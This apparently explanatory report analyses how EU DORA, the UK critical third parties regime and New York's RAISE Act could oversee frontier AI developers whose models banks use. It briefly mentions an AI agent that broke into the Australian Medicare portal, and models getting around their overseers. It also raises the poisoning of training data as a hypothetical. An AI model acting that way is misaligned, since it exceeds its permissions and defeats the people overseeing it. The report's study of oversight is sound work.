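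Under Article 30, every contract must describe the service, state where the supplier will process data and oblige the supplier to cooperate with the bank's supervisors. Some services support a "critical or important" function, roughly one whose failure would seriously harm the bank or put it in breach of financial law. For these, the contract must also include:

- "unrestricted rights of access, inspection and audit" for the bank and its supervisor
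- precise performance targets, and notice of anything that might materially affect the service
- a duty on the supplier to take part in simulated attacks on the bank's systems
- a transition period in which the supplier keeps the service running while the bank moves elsewhere

The American guidance of 2023 suggests similar clauses, but an American bank that cannot get them may record the failure and accept the risk. DORA makes the clauses compulsory. This should strengthen each bank's position, because a supplier that refuses one European bank will face the same demand from all the others. Some evidence suggests that this worked with cloud companies. Eurofi's *Cyber and digital operational resilience* (2026) reports that a speaker from one large supplier told a 2026 conference it had started offering DORA's contract terms in 2024, before the law applied.

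Using these rights may be harder than obtaining them. According to DORA's recitals, financial firms have had trouble enforcing audit rights already in their contracts. Article 30 also lets a bank and its supplier agree on another form of assurance if an audit would affect other customers' rights. A developer that serves thousands of customers from the same computers would probably ask for this often.

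### A register of every technology contract

Article 28 requires each firm to keep a register of all its contracts for technology services and mark the ones that support critical or important functions. At least once a year, the firm must report its new contracts and the types of supplier to its supervisor, and it must hand over the full register if the supervisor asks. It must also tell the supervisor in good time about any planned contract that would support a critical or important function.

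By combining these registers, the authorities can see which suppliers many firms share. They may still miss a model that reaches banks inside a vendor's product, as Claude does in the FIS anti-money-laundering agent. To trace such models, they can require a supplier they have already designated to name the companies it has outsourced work to.

DORA uses this information to monitor dependence on suppliers but does not limit that dependence. Before signing a contract for a critical function, a bank must consider whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the bank already relies on it heavily. According to the recitals, lawmakers considered strict caps inappropriate at this stage, partly because caps would restrict firms' freedom to choose suppliers.

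### How a supplier becomes critical

The ESAs designate suppliers in two steps. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1502* (2024) sets numerical tests for the first step, and a supplier must pass all of them. The tests count only services that support critical or important functions.

| What the ESAs measure | What a supplier must reach |
|---|---|
| Reach | Customers that make up at least 10% of the firms in one category, such as banks or insurers, and hold at least 10% of that category's assets |
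| Systemic banks | One bank of global systemic importance, or three other systemically important banks, or one such bank with an especially high score |
| Other systemic firms | One systemic market operator, such as an exchange or clearing house, or three other systemic firms |
| Substitutability | At least 10% of the firms in a category have no alternative supplier with enough capacity, or would find it highly difficult to move |

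In the second step, the ESAs assess factors that are harder to quantify, such as how badly an interruption would affect customers and how much they depend on one another. A supplier then has six weeks to respond before the ESAs decide. Oversight starts within a month of designation, and the ESAs update the list every year.

### What the overseer can demand

Each critical supplier's lead overseer is whichever of the three European Supervisory Authorities (ESAs) covers the sector with the largest share of the assets held by the supplier's customers. A joint team of staff from the ESAs and national supervisors examines the supplier, which pays the full cost through fees.

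The overseer can start with a simple request for information, which the supplier may decline. If the overseer issues a formal decision instead, the supplier has to answer. The overseer can also enter business premises, seal records, take copies and summon the supplier's representatives to explain what it finds. Within three months of finishing an inspection or investigation, it issues recommendations. These may concern security updates, encryption, quality, contract terms or the use of subcontractors.

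A supplier that withholds information, resists an inspection or fails to report on what it has done about a recommendation faces a daily penalty after a grace period of at least 30 days. The penalty can reach 1 per cent of the company's average daily worldwide turnover and last for up to six months. For a company with an annual turnover of €36.5 billion, or €100 million a day, the maximum is €1 million a day. Over six months that comes to about €180 million, or half a per cent of annual turnover.

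The penalty does not apply to a supplier's failure to follow the recommendation. A supplier could admit inspectors, hand over every document, report truthfully that it had changed nothing, and owe no penalty.

### Article 42: when a supplier says no

Suppose the ESAs have designated a frontier developer, and its overseer recommends that it give banks 90 days' notice before replacing a model, so that small banks have time to test the new one. The developer has 60 days to accept the recommendation or explain why it will not. It replies that it cannot leave a security flaw unfixed for 90 days while banks test the new model.

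If the overseer finds this explanation insufficient, it must publish the company's name and the nature of the disagreement, unless publication would do disproportionate damage or threaten financial stability. National supervisors then tell the banks they supervise about the risk, and each bank has to take it into account. A bank might, for example, keep a second model ready or have investigators review every alert for a week after each change.

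If a supervisor thinks a bank has done too little about a risk from a supplier, it must warn the bank that it may intervene within 60 days unless the bank makes suitable contractual arrangements. The supervisor may then, "as a measure of last resort", order the bank to suspend all or part of its use of the service until the supplier has dealt with the risk. If necessary, it may order the bank to end the contract.

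The warning that comes before a suspension concerns the bank's own failure to manage the risk, so a bank with a good workaround should be able to keep using a supplier that rejected the recommendation. This is fair to the bank, but it weakens the pressure on the supplier, because each workaround means one fewer customer that might have to leave. The banks also bear the cost of the workarounds, while the developer keeps replacing models at short notice.

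DORA also relies on customers to enforce other requirements. If a supplier opposes an inspection, the overseer must warn it that supervisors may require its financial customers to end their contracts. A designated supplier based outside the EU must set up an EU subsidiary within 12 months of its designation, or financial firms may not use it.

### Whether supervisors would carry out the threat

The ESAs designate a supplier partly because its customers would struggle to replace it, and the same difficulty makes a suspension dangerous. Suppose 300 banks use one model to check payments against sanctions lists, and 200 of them have no tested replacement. An immediate suspension would force those 200 to check payments by hand or delay them. Article 42 requires supervisors to weigh this danger and give firms enough time to carry out their exit plans. The developer knows this too, so it would probably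 doubt that supervisors would disrupt 200 banks' payments over a notice period.

The threat of a partial suspension is more credible. Supervisors could stop banks from putting the model to new uses, or let them use an agent to draft reports but not to release payments. The threat of suspension should also become more credible as banks prepare to leave the supplier. DORA requires them to have exit plans for critical functions and to test those plans.

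Supervisors would also need to act together, because if one country alone suspended its banks' use of a popular model, those banks would be at a disadvantage. Each supervisor decides for its own firms, in agreement with the lead overseer. The overseer can urge other supervisors to follow, but only through a confidential, non-binding opinion. The ECB could have more effect, because it could order all the largest banks in the euro area to act at the same time.

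Even a complete suspension might not hurt a frontier developer much. If European financial firms provided 3 per cent of its revenue, losing all of them for six months would cost it 1.5 per cent of a year's revenue. It might worry more about the public notice, which its customers in other industries and countries could read. A software company that sells mainly to banks would lose far more from a suspension, so Article 42 is probably strongest against the kind of vendor that American examiners could already influence.

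There is no public sign that the authorities have yet imposed a daily penalty or ordered a suspension, so these are predictions.

### The first 19 suppliers

To choose the first critical suppliers, the ESAs identified candidates from firms' registers and then assessed them with national supervisors, according to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025). On 18 November 2025 they published a list of 19. According to TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA*, it includes Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft, as well as data centre operators, telecommunications companies and specialist financial technology firms. The list does not include Anthropic or OpenAI.

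PwC Legal (2026) reports that the ESAs then drafted oversight plans for 2026, prepared to collect fees and set up the joint examination teams. The framework became fully operational in January 2026, with dedicated staff from the ECB, according to a March contribution published by Eurofi. The supplier's representative at the later conference called the first contacts constructive and said one priority for 2026 was to help supervisors understand how very large cloud systems work. The overseers probably need that help, but it means they are learning about a company's technology largely from the company itself.

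The overseers soon turned to the cyber risks from Claude Mythos and similar models as well. On 7 July the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's whole financial system, warned about cyberattacks that use frontier models. The ESAs supported the warning the same day, according to ESMA's *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (2026). On 31 July they published a statement asking financial firms to improve how they prevent, detect and manage such attacks. As overseers, the ESAs had also begun asking relevant critical suppliers how those suppliers identify and manage the risks, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models*.

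According to GRC Report's *EU Financial Regulators Warn Frontier AI Is Compressing the Time*, the July statement created no new rules, and the ESAs planned broader examinations of critical suppliers throughout 2027. Goodwin's *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026) advised technology suppliers to expect their financial customers to take a risk-based approach, including in the contract terms they ask for. The statement would therefore mostly affect a developer outside the list of critical suppliers through its customers. The overseers could question Google Cloud, whose parent company trains frontier models, but had no such power over Anthropic, even though its model had caused much of the alarm.

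Some people wanted faster action against the suppliers already on the list. On 3 December, *European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported calls for the authorities to act on poor patching by big technology companies. DORA lets an overseer make recommendations on this, since Article 35 mentions patches by name. If a company were slow to follow them, the overseer would again have to rely on Article 42, but supervisors could hardly order every bank to stop using a major cloud provider because its patches were late.

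### The Paris conference of December 2026

Officials met in Paris on 2 December 2026 to discuss how DORA's oversight was working. They indicated that specialist AI developers were likely to meet the criteria for designation in future, according to Business Quarter's *European regulators consider direct AI supervision* (2026). Marc Andries, DORA's joint oversight director, indicated that AI companies had expressed interest in joining the framework. The officials announced no designation and gave no timetable. PYMNTS's *AI Providers Could Face Direct EU Financial Oversight* (2026) reported only that DORA could "eventually" extend to such companies.

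The companies' interest matters because a supplier can apply to be designated, and the ESAs must decide within six months. A developer that applied in December 2026 would have an answer by June 2027. It is not entirely clear whether an applicant must meet the usual criteria. Article 31 refers to the ordinary designation procedure, but a recital describes applications as an option for suppliers that the criteria do not automatically include.

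A developer might volunteer for designation because one team of official inspectors would be easier to handle than hundreds of banks using their audit rights separately, although the banks would keep those rights. It might also hope that banks would treat designation as a mark of quality, which is what American officials feared when they kept their own examinations secret. In Europe the designation is public, and the supplier must tell its financial customers about it.

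### Testing a specialist developer against the criteria

Whether the officials' prediction is right depends on how the ESAs count the banks that use a developer's models. Suppose a developer sells only AI models and the EU has 1,000 banks. Seventy of them, or 7 per cent, rent the developer's models directly for critical functions. Another 80 use the models for such functions through a cloud company or inside a vendor's product.

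The developer fails the 10 per cent test if the ESAs count only its direct contracts. If they include the other 80 banks, its share rises to 15 per cent and it passes. Article 31 supports including them because it requires the ESAs to consider reliance on a supplier "directly or indirectly, through subcontracting arrangements", and the delegated regulation allows the ESAs to designate subcontractors. But the formula for the 10 per cent test refers to firms that receive services from the supplier, so the developer could argue that the 80 banks receive their services from someone else.

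The 150 banks must also hold at least 10 per cent of all banks' assets, which is likely if they include a few of the largest. A developer that sold only to the 20 largest banks would easily pass the assets test, but would fail the test on the number of customers because it would serve just 2 per cent of banks. It might still qualify through a smaller category, such as one with 15 clearing houses, where two customers are more than 10 per cent of the total.

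Next, the ESAs would count only critical or important functions. Investigating money laundering would probably qualify, because a serious failure could put a bank in breach of the law, but polishing press releases would not. Each bank first judges its own functions, and it has some reason to rate a function lower, since a critical one needs the stricter contract. In the British survey of 2024, firms rated few of their foundation-model applications as highly material, though the share may well have grown as banks have started to use agents.

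The developer would probably pass the test for systemic banks quickly, because one global bank as a customer is enough. It would also need at least one systemic market operator or three other systemic firms among its customers.

Substitutability looks like the hardest test to meet. At least 10 per cent of all banks would have to lack a suitable alternative to the model or find it highly difficult to move. If 15 per cent of banks use the model for critical functions, that means two-thirds of those users. Several developers sell comparable models, and a bank's engineers may be able to connect a different one within days. But the bank would then have to repeat its tests, and a bank that gets the model inside a vendor's product may have to change the whole product. Rival developers may also lack the computing power to take on all 150 banks.

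The officials' forecast seems plausible for the most widely used developers, if the ESAs count indirect use and estimate realistically how long it takes to replace a model. But a developer whose customers could easily leave might escape designation even if a hidden fault in its model affected all 150 banks at once.

### European subsidiaries and American parents

Critics often object that the ESAs may designate a company in Dublin or Luxembourg while the important decisions are made in the United States. National Technology's *AWS, Google, Microsoft and others considered ‘critical’ tech providers to financial sector* reported that the ESAs had named the European arms of Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Microsoft and others. Clancy and Pielichata's *Risk managers question US reach of Dora third-party list* (January 2026) reported that regulators' control over cloud companies could still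 be limited.

DORA's recitals partly answer this objection. The subsidiary gives the ESAs a company within the EU to notify, question and fine, which would be much harder if the supplier had no European presence. The overseer can demand all the information it needs, and the threat of daily penalties gives the subsidiary a strong reason to obtain documents from its parent. The ESAs also consider the whole group's services when deciding whether a supplier is critical.

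The objection is stronger for inspections. The overseer can inspect premises outside the EU only if the supplier consents, the country's authorities do not object, and the inspection relates directly to services for EU financial firms. If an American developer refused, the overseer would have to work from the documents it had and take the gap into account in its recommendations. The penalties may also be weaker than they look. DORA bases them on the critical supplier's worldwide turnover, and a subsidiary could argue that this means its own sales, not the whole group's.

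The ESAs can make cooperation agreements with foreign authorities, and signed one with British regulators in January 2026. These agreements cannot oblige a foreign authority to act, and the largest frontier developers are mostly American. European overseers could probably check how a developer delivers its service to European banks. They would find it much harder to check how it trained the model if it did so in California and did not agree to an inspection.

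### Which upstream risks DORA covers

DORA suits the first kind of upstream risk, a service that fails or changes without warning. The overseer has to assess a critical supplier's security, continuity, quality and incident handling, and how easily customers can move their data elsewhere. If a developer replaced its model overnight and the FIS agent stopped flagging certain transfers, the overseer could investigate how the developer tests and releases updates, and recommend a better process.

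DORA covers shared faults less clearly. The overseer must look at the testing of a supplier's systems and the integrity of its data, so it could reasonably ask how a developer protects training data from tampering. It can also recommend changes that prevent "single points of failure". A model that misjudges a type of shell company is harder to address, because the service is secure, available and working as designed. The overseer could call this a quality problem, but the developer might answer that DORA concerns the reliability of technology and leaves the soundness of a bank's decisions to the bank. In either case, the examiners would need to know how to evaluate models, but DORA requires them to have expertise only in technology and operational risk.

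DORA mostly does not cover misuse by outsiders. It requires banks and critical suppliers to strengthen their defences, but a criminal's subscription to a frontier model is not a service to a financial firm. An overseer therefore could not easily use its powers to decide who may buy the model or what safeguards the model must have.

Whether DORA covers the last kind of harm, which comes from a developer's own training and internal use, depends on what the developer uses its systems for. DORA's inspections cover systems "used for, or contributing to" services for financial firms. The weights of a model that banks already use should qualify, so an overseer could check whether they might be stolen, but a test model on a separate research network probably would not. Designating OpenAI under DORA would therefore have given the overseer little reason to look for the agent that broke into the Australian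 Medicare portal.

These limits are partly deliberate. DORA's recitals describe its oversight system as suitable only for digital resilience in finance and say it should not become a model for other areas of financial supervision. The EU's separate AI Act places duties on the developers of general-purpose models. A review of DORA is due by January 2028, according to EU Monitor's *Regulation 2022/2554* (2022), and could let overseers penalise a supplier that rejects a recommendation, without first turning to its customers.

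## The United Kingdom: cloud companies designated before AI developers

In 2021 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole British financial system, called for more control over the system's technology suppliers. It had been monitoring firms' reliance on them since 2017, and concluded that depending on a few cloud companies and other suppliers for vital services could make the system less stable "in the absence of greater direct regulatory oversight" (HM Treasury, *Critical Third Parties Approach to Designation*, 2024). The regulators later wrote that some suppliers can become so critical that no single firm can adequately monitor or manage the risk to the system (Bank of England, *The Regulators’ approach to the oversight of critical third parties*, 2024).

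The government accepted the argument in 2022, and the Financial Services and Markets Act 2023 gave regulators powers over the suppliers themselves. The detailed rules took effect on 1 January 2025, but they bind only companies that the Treasury has designated, and it designated none for the first eighteen months. The rules therefore did not yet apply to Amazon when its outage in October 2025 affected customers of Lloyds Bank.

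### Who decides, and on what test

The Treasury chooses the suppliers, and three regulators then oversee them together: the Bank of England, the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank that supervises banks and insurers. Each has issued its own rules, but the three sets are identical in substance.

The powers are in the *Financial Services and Markets Act 2000*, which the 2023 Act amended. The Treasury may designate a supplier only if it believes that a failure or disruption of the supplier's services to financial firms could threaten "the stability of, or confidence in, the UK financial system". It must consider how heavily essential activities depend on the services, and the number and type of firms that use them.

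In practice the regulators usually recommend candidates. They also consider whether firms could find a substitute in time and whether the supplier has direct access to firms' data or other assets. HM Treasury expects to take about six months over each recommendation, which in most cases includes three months for the company to comment. Parliament does not vote on the result.

This test is much looser than the EU's, which has numerical thresholds that a supplier must meet to be designated. A developer that sold only to the 20 largest banks would fail the EU's test on the number of customers, but the Treasury could still designate it because of how important those banks are. The Treasury could also designate a developer whose customers could easily switch to a rival, since the lack of a substitute is only one consideration. But it can choose to wait, because no threshold obliges it to act.

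### What a designated company must do

The PRA Rulebook sets out the duties. A designated company must:

- assess its own compliance within three months, and then every year
- map the people, technology and suppliers behind each important service within 12 months
- test regularly whether it could keep each service running through a severe but plausible disruption
- rehearse its response to an incident with a sample of its customers within 12 months, and at least every two years after that
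- report serious incidents to the regulators and the affected firms as soon as practicable, and later explain the root causes as far as it knows them

A designated company must also test and approve any change to a service before introducing it. Nearly all of these duties apply only to "systemic third party services", meaning services whose failure could threaten the financial system. The main exception is the duty to be open with the regulators, which applies to everything the company provides to financial firms.

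Much of this depends on the company's own judgement. It writes the self-assessment, designs the tests and decides how much disruption to each service is tolerable. When the regulators consulted on the rules, suppliers asked them to rely as far as possible on existing certificates and tests, while banks wanted more information and accountability. The regulators replied in the Bank of England's *PS16/24* (2024) that a certificate can confirm that a company has a security control but may not show that the control works. This distinction was sensible, since a bank that relies on an auditor's report about a developer has the same difficulty.

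One of the 62 respondents saw no evidence that suppliers needed to become more resilient and doubted that the regulators were competent to oversee them. The regulators kept the regime but said they would concentrate on understanding each company in the first year after its designation. They are therefore unlikely to demand major changes from any company before the middle of 2027.

### Orders instead of recommendations

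The biggest difference from the EU is that British regulators can give a designated supplier direct orders. Under section 312N of the Act, a regulator may direct the supplier to do or stop doing something if this appears "necessary or expedient" for advancing the regulator's objectives. An EU overseer can only make recommendations. If the supplier refuses to follow them, national supervisors may eventually make its customers suspend their use of the service.

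In the earlier example, an EU overseer recommended that a developer give banks 90 days' notice before replacing a model, and the developer refused. If the Treasury had designated that developer, a British regulator could order it to give the notice. The developer could object and take the matter to a tribunal. The order would normally take effect only after any review was over, unless the regulator reasonably considered it necessary to act sooner.

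A company that follows an order meant to protect the financial system is immune from claims for damages, provided it acts in good faith and respects human rights law. The immunity could matter if the order forced the company to break a contract with another customer.

The regulators can demand information, commission an expert's report, enter premises with a warrant and, if they suspect a breach, appoint investigators. They can also demand information from other companies in the supplier's group, which should make it harder for a European subsidiary to claim that its American parent has the documents.

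The consequences of ignoring an order are less clear. The Act's chapter on critical third parties contains no power to fine. A regulator can publicly censure the company, attach conditions to its services, ban it from serving financial firms, or ban those firms from using its services. But the regulator may impose conditions or a ban only if satisfied that doing so will not threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The Treasury designates a company because losing its services could pose that threat, so a complete and immediate ban on a large cloud company is close to impossible.

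The regulator could more easily justify a narrower measure, such as stopping the company from signing up new banks for one service. British regulators are therefore better placed than their EU counterparts to tell a supplier what to do, but they face much the same problem if it refuses.

### The committee's deadline and the first designations

In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee, a group of MPs who scrutinise the Treasury and the financial regulators, reported that the authorities were not doing enough about the risks of AI in finance. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026), the committee wanted the FCA to publish practical guidance on AI, and the FCA and the Bank to run AI-specific stress tests. It also said that the Treasury must designate "the major AI and cloud providers" by the end of 2026.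 Lewis Silkin's *Treasury Select Committee says that current approach to AI in financial services* (2026) reported the committee's complaint that the regime had existed for more than a year without a single designation.

The Treasury and the regulators replied in April. The Treasury agreed that someone had to manage the risks, but pointed out that existing rules already required financial firms to do so. It was gathering evidence on possible designations, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026). It expected to make its first decisions by the end of the year, but did not promise that any of them would concern an AI company.

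On 10 July the Treasury announced that it was designating Amazon Web Services EMEA SARL, Google Cloud EMEA Limited, Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited and Oracle Corporation UK Limited. The designations took effect three days later. All four companies publicly supported the regime's aims or promised to comply, according to the Treasury's press release, *UK financial system strengthened with new safeguards for major technology providers* (2026). Their first self-assessments were due by mid-October, and their supplier maps are due by July 2027.

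Meg Hillier, who chairs the Treasury Committee, welcomed the announcement. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), she added that the government might at some point have to consider designating particular AI companies too. This was much softer than her committee's demand in January.

The next round did not include an AI developer either. On 17 November the Treasury designated BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, bringing the total to nine, as reported in *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). BlackRock is on the list because many financial institutions use its investment software, and Form3 because it processes payments. By early December there was no sign that the Treasury had designated Anthropic or OpenAI, so it had met half of the committee's request with less than a month left. Google trains frontier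 models, but the Treasury designated its cloud company because it is one of the largest cloud suppliers to British finance.

### Whether it made sense to start with the cloud

There was a reasonable case for designating cloud companies first. If a large cloud company fails, a bank may lose its payments, website and AI tools all at once, whereas losing one model in 2024 would have been only a nuisance for most firms. Regulators also know how to check data centres and backups. Many banks rent frontier models through a cloud company, so designating the cloud companies might give regulators some influence over the models too.

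The case for waiting has weakened. A survey by the Bank and the FCA found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of high-materiality systems, according to *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026). In July the Financial Policy Committee said that advances in frontier AI had increased the risks to financial stability from cyberattacks and operational failures, and that this made it important to get the regime working.

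In his review of AI in retail finance for the FCA, Sheldon Mills predicted that much of the sector's critical infrastructure would run on AI by 2030. He asked the FCA to consider coordinating its rules for firms more closely with its oversight of critical suppliers. He also wanted it to examine whether tools such as ChatGPT and Claude should come under financial regulation, according to The News International's *UK regulator may bring ChatGPT, Claude under its rules* (2026). That proposal concerns consumers who ask a chatbot what to do with their money, and it would not require the Treasury to find that the financial system depends on the developer.

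Regulators may soon have better evidence about that dependence. From 18 March 2027, firms covered by new reporting rules must keep a register of their important suppliers and submit it every year. Morrison Foerster's *UK Announces List of First Critical Third Parties* (2026) notes that the FCA expects these registers to help it identify candidates for designation.

But the process is slow compared with the pace of AI development. Suppose the regulators receive the first registers in spring 2027 and recommend a developer that June. If the Treasury takes its usual six months, it would designate the developer around the end of the year, and the developer would not have to finish mapping its suppliers until the end of 2028. The regulators can recommend a company before the registers arrive, so they could save time by using what they already know.

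### When a cloud company hosts someone else's model

Suppose thirty British banks use Claude through Amazon's cloud to screen payments for fraud. The Treasury has designated Amazon's cloud company but not Anthropic. How much of what Anthropic does can the regulators oversee through Amazon?

This depends first on whether hosting Claude counts as a systemic service. The Treasury tells each company which of its services count, but the July announcements named only the companies. AWS has stressed that the rules cover only some of its services. If the authorities listed only storage and basic computing, the duties on testing and incidents would not cover the Claude service directly. The regulators could still ask Amazon about it, because their policy allows them to request information on a service that could become systemic if it is adopted rapidly. They could also treat several connected services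 as one.

If the service counts, the regulators must decide whether Anthropic is a "key nth-party provider", the rules' term for anyone in the supply chain who is "essential to the delivery" of a systemic service. Anthropic looks essential to a service that consists of running Claude. Amazon might argue that the service is a platform offering many models, so no single developer is essential, or that it could keep running the current version of Claude without Anthropic's help.

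A late change to the rules makes it harder to exclude the developer. The draft covered only key "service" providers, but the regulators removed the word "service" so that the rule would cover every essential provider. A developer that only hands over a finished model still provides something the cloud company needs, even if that might not count as a service.

Amazon's duty towards a key provider is modest. It must take "reasonable steps" to ensure that Anthropic knows about the rules, cooperates with Amazon in meeting them, and gives the regulators access to relevant information. Amazon could write these requirements into its next contract with Anthropic. If Anthropic refused, a serious attempt might still be enough for Amazon to comply. The regulators could not demand the information directly from Anthropic, because their powers extend only to Amazon and to persons connected with it, such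 as members of its group and its controllers. An unrelated developer that supplies a model does not obviously count as a connected person.

This is indirect supervision again, with Amazon in the bank's place. Amazon is a far more important customer for a developer than a community bank, and it has engineers who can ask good questions. However, it also makes money by selling access to Claude, and Anthropic could offer its models through a competing cloud, so Amazon may be reluctant to press Anthropic very hard.

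The position would be different if the thirty banks used Gemini through Google Cloud. The model would come from the same corporate group as the cloud company, so the regulators could demand relevant information from the part of Google that trained it. They would have more power over one developer than another simply because of who owns the cloud company, even if the two models posed the same risk.

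### An outage and a wrong answer

Suppose the regulators treat the Claude service as systemic, and it goes down for six hours on a Monday morning. The rules work well in this case. Amazon must tell the regulators and the thirty banks what happened, how long the repair should take and, if known, the cause. It should already have tested how it would cope with losing the service, and must have set a limit on tolerable disruption. It makes little difference whether the fault began in Amazon's data centre or in Anthropic's software, because Amazon has the duty to report either way. But the final report could lack detail if Anthropic had caused the problem and would not explain it.

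A wrong answer is a harder case. Suppose the thirty banks together face 1,000 fraudulent payments a day. The old version of the model catches 950 of them, and a new version catches 800. Missed frauds rise from 50 to 200 a day, although the service stays available and answers as quickly as before.

The rules might cover this, because their definition of disruption includes a service "not performing as intended". The regulators could argue that banks pay for a model that recognises fraud, and that the model has become worse at it. Amazon could answer that its service is to run the model and return its output, and that this service has performed as intended. A contract that promised a minimum detection rate would settle the question, but a cloud company would be reluctant to promise one for another company's model. The regulators would also have to show that the disruption was serious before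 Amazon had to report it.

Amazon may not know that anything is wrong. It cannot tell which payments were fraudulent, and the banks may find out only when customers complain weeks later. The duty to test changes beforehand helps somewhat, since replacing the model is a change to the service. Amazon could check that the new version works and does well on general tests, but it would not normally have the banks' records of past fraud. The regulators acknowledged in 2024 that suppliers may not know how their customers use a service.

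If the banks did discover the problem, a regulator could help all of them with a single order directing Amazon to bring back the old version. Detection would return to 950 in 1,000. This would be much faster than telling thirty banks to improve their testing, but it would not help another twenty banks that rented the new version directly from Anthropic.

It also would not help if every version had the fault, as with the tampered training data in the earlier example. An order to Amazon could at most remove the model from the banks' systems, and the repair would be up to Anthropic. Meanwhile, the banks might not hear about the problem from either company. The regulators dropped a proposal that could have required designated companies to disclose unrepaired security weaknesses, because respondents warned that attackers might exploit them.

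Designating Anthropic as well would give the regulators someone to question about the training, but the extent of their powers over it is uncertain. They may make rules only about a supplier's services to financial firms, but the Act does not expressly limit their orders in the same way. On a literal reading, they could order a designated developer to change how it protects training data if this would advance financial stability. The developer would argue before the tribunal that Parliament meant the whole regime to cover only services to financial firms. The FCA's *UK financial regulators to begin overseeing Critical Third Parties announced by Treasury* (2026) would support that argument, because it describes the regulators' oversight as limited to the resilience of those services.

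### What the thirty banks still have to do

Designation does not reduce the banks' duties. Each of the thirty must still check Amazon before signing a contract, manage the risks and plan for a failure. The Treasury told the committee in July that designation "does not imply any judgement on the quality, security or reliability" of a supplier's services. It evidently did not want designation to be mistaken for approval. Many American community banks have the impression that regulators have approved the established core providers.

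The banks get more information than before. A designated company must give customers of its systemic services the results of its tests, a version of its annual self-assessment, and the limit it has set on disruption. A small bank that could never have audited Amazon will receive these without bargaining for them. If the disclosures reveal a serious weakness, the bank must decide for itself what to do about it, unless a regulator has restricted the service.

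None of these documents is likely to show how many frauds the model misses. A bank would have to find that out by testing the new version on its own past cases, and the Treasury's designation of its supplier would not excuse a failure to do so. If the bank had to compensate customers for the extra fraud, it would probably have to rely on its contract to recover anything from Amazon, because the Act exempts critical third parties from the provision that normally allows claims for damages when someone breaks the regulators' rules.

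## New York: one department over banks and frontier developers

The British Treasury can place a developer under direct oversight only if it believes that a failure at that company could threaten the financial system. By contrast, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act imposes duties on frontier developers whether or not any bank uses their models. The state's financial regulator, the Department of Financial Services (DFS), will administer those duties, and it already supervises how banks and insurers manage their vendors. From 1 January 2027, DFS will therefore receive information both from developers directly and through the financial institutions that use their models.

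### An AI office inside a financial regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's note. Section 1420, published as New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), describes the office that implements the Act as "within the department of financial services" and reporting to the superintendent, who heads the department. Developers pay for the office, called DIGIT (Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust), through fees.

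DIGIT is very new. In September, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported that its first full-time employee would be Marc Gilman, a technology lawyer who had run compliance at an AI security company. The office opened its registration portal on 10 November. A week later the state's attorney general, who can sue developers under the Act, announced an enforcement unit that was still hiring (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

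DFS supervises state-chartered banks, insurers and the state-licensed branches of foreign banks. JPMorgan Chase's main bank has a national charter, so the OCC supervises it instead. Amalgamated Bank, one of the first users of the FIS anti-money-laundering agent, has a New York charter, so DFS can ask the bank how it uses the agent.

### What DFS can learn from banks and insurers

DFS's cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires each institution to have a written policy on outside service providers. The policy must cover how the institution assesses a provider's risks, what security it expects, and how it checks the provider before and after signing a contract. An institution must also tell DFS within 72 hours of determining that a serious cyber incident has affected it, even if the incident happened at a provider.

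In October 2025, DFS issued its *Guidance on Managing Risks Related to Third-Party Service Providers*, which explains the existing rules without creating new ones. It suggests contract clauses on acceptable uses of AI and on whether a provider may train models with the institution's data. It also recommends that institutions find out which subcontractors a provider uses.

A DFS examiner could therefore ask Amalgamated for its file on FIS and see which data the agent can open, who reviews its conclusions and what FIS promised about subcontractors. The file would probably contain much less about Anthropic, because Part 500 defines a service provider as a company that serves the institution and has access to its non-public information. Anthropic serves FIS, and FIS says client data stays on infrastructure FIS controls.

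### What developers must publish and report

The Act defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on developers whose revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires these companies to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain, among other things, how the developer:

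- decides whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk
- protects the weights of unreleased models from theft or tampering
- manages the risks of using its own models internally, including a model getting around its overseers

When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results, which it can do in a system card. Every three months, or on another agreed schedule, it must also send DIGIT a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. Banks would not normally be entitled to see this confidential summary.

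| | Through banks and insurers | Directly from developers |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those the institution uses | All frontier models, including unreleased ones |
| Regular information | Vendor policies, contracts and due diligence files | Public frameworks, release reports and confidential summaries on internal use |
| 72-hour reports | Cyber incidents that affect the institution | "Critical safety incidents", whoever the victim is |
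| Detail about use | The task, the data and the human checks | Mostly the developer's intended uses |

A developer's obligations depend heavily on what it writes in its own framework, because it sets its own thresholds and a vague framework is easier to follow than a precise one. The developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, but it must describe the omissions and keep the unredacted version for five years. DIGIT may consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks, under the rulemaking power in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026).

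The Act gives DIGIT no express power to inspect a developer, test an unreleased model or delay its release. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a large developer's first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company that barely qualifies as large, $1 million is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428*, as published by Public.Law, sets a penalty of $1,000 a day for failing to register, or $365,000 over a year. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the attorney general's penalties apply only to large ones.

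### A dangerous capability found before release

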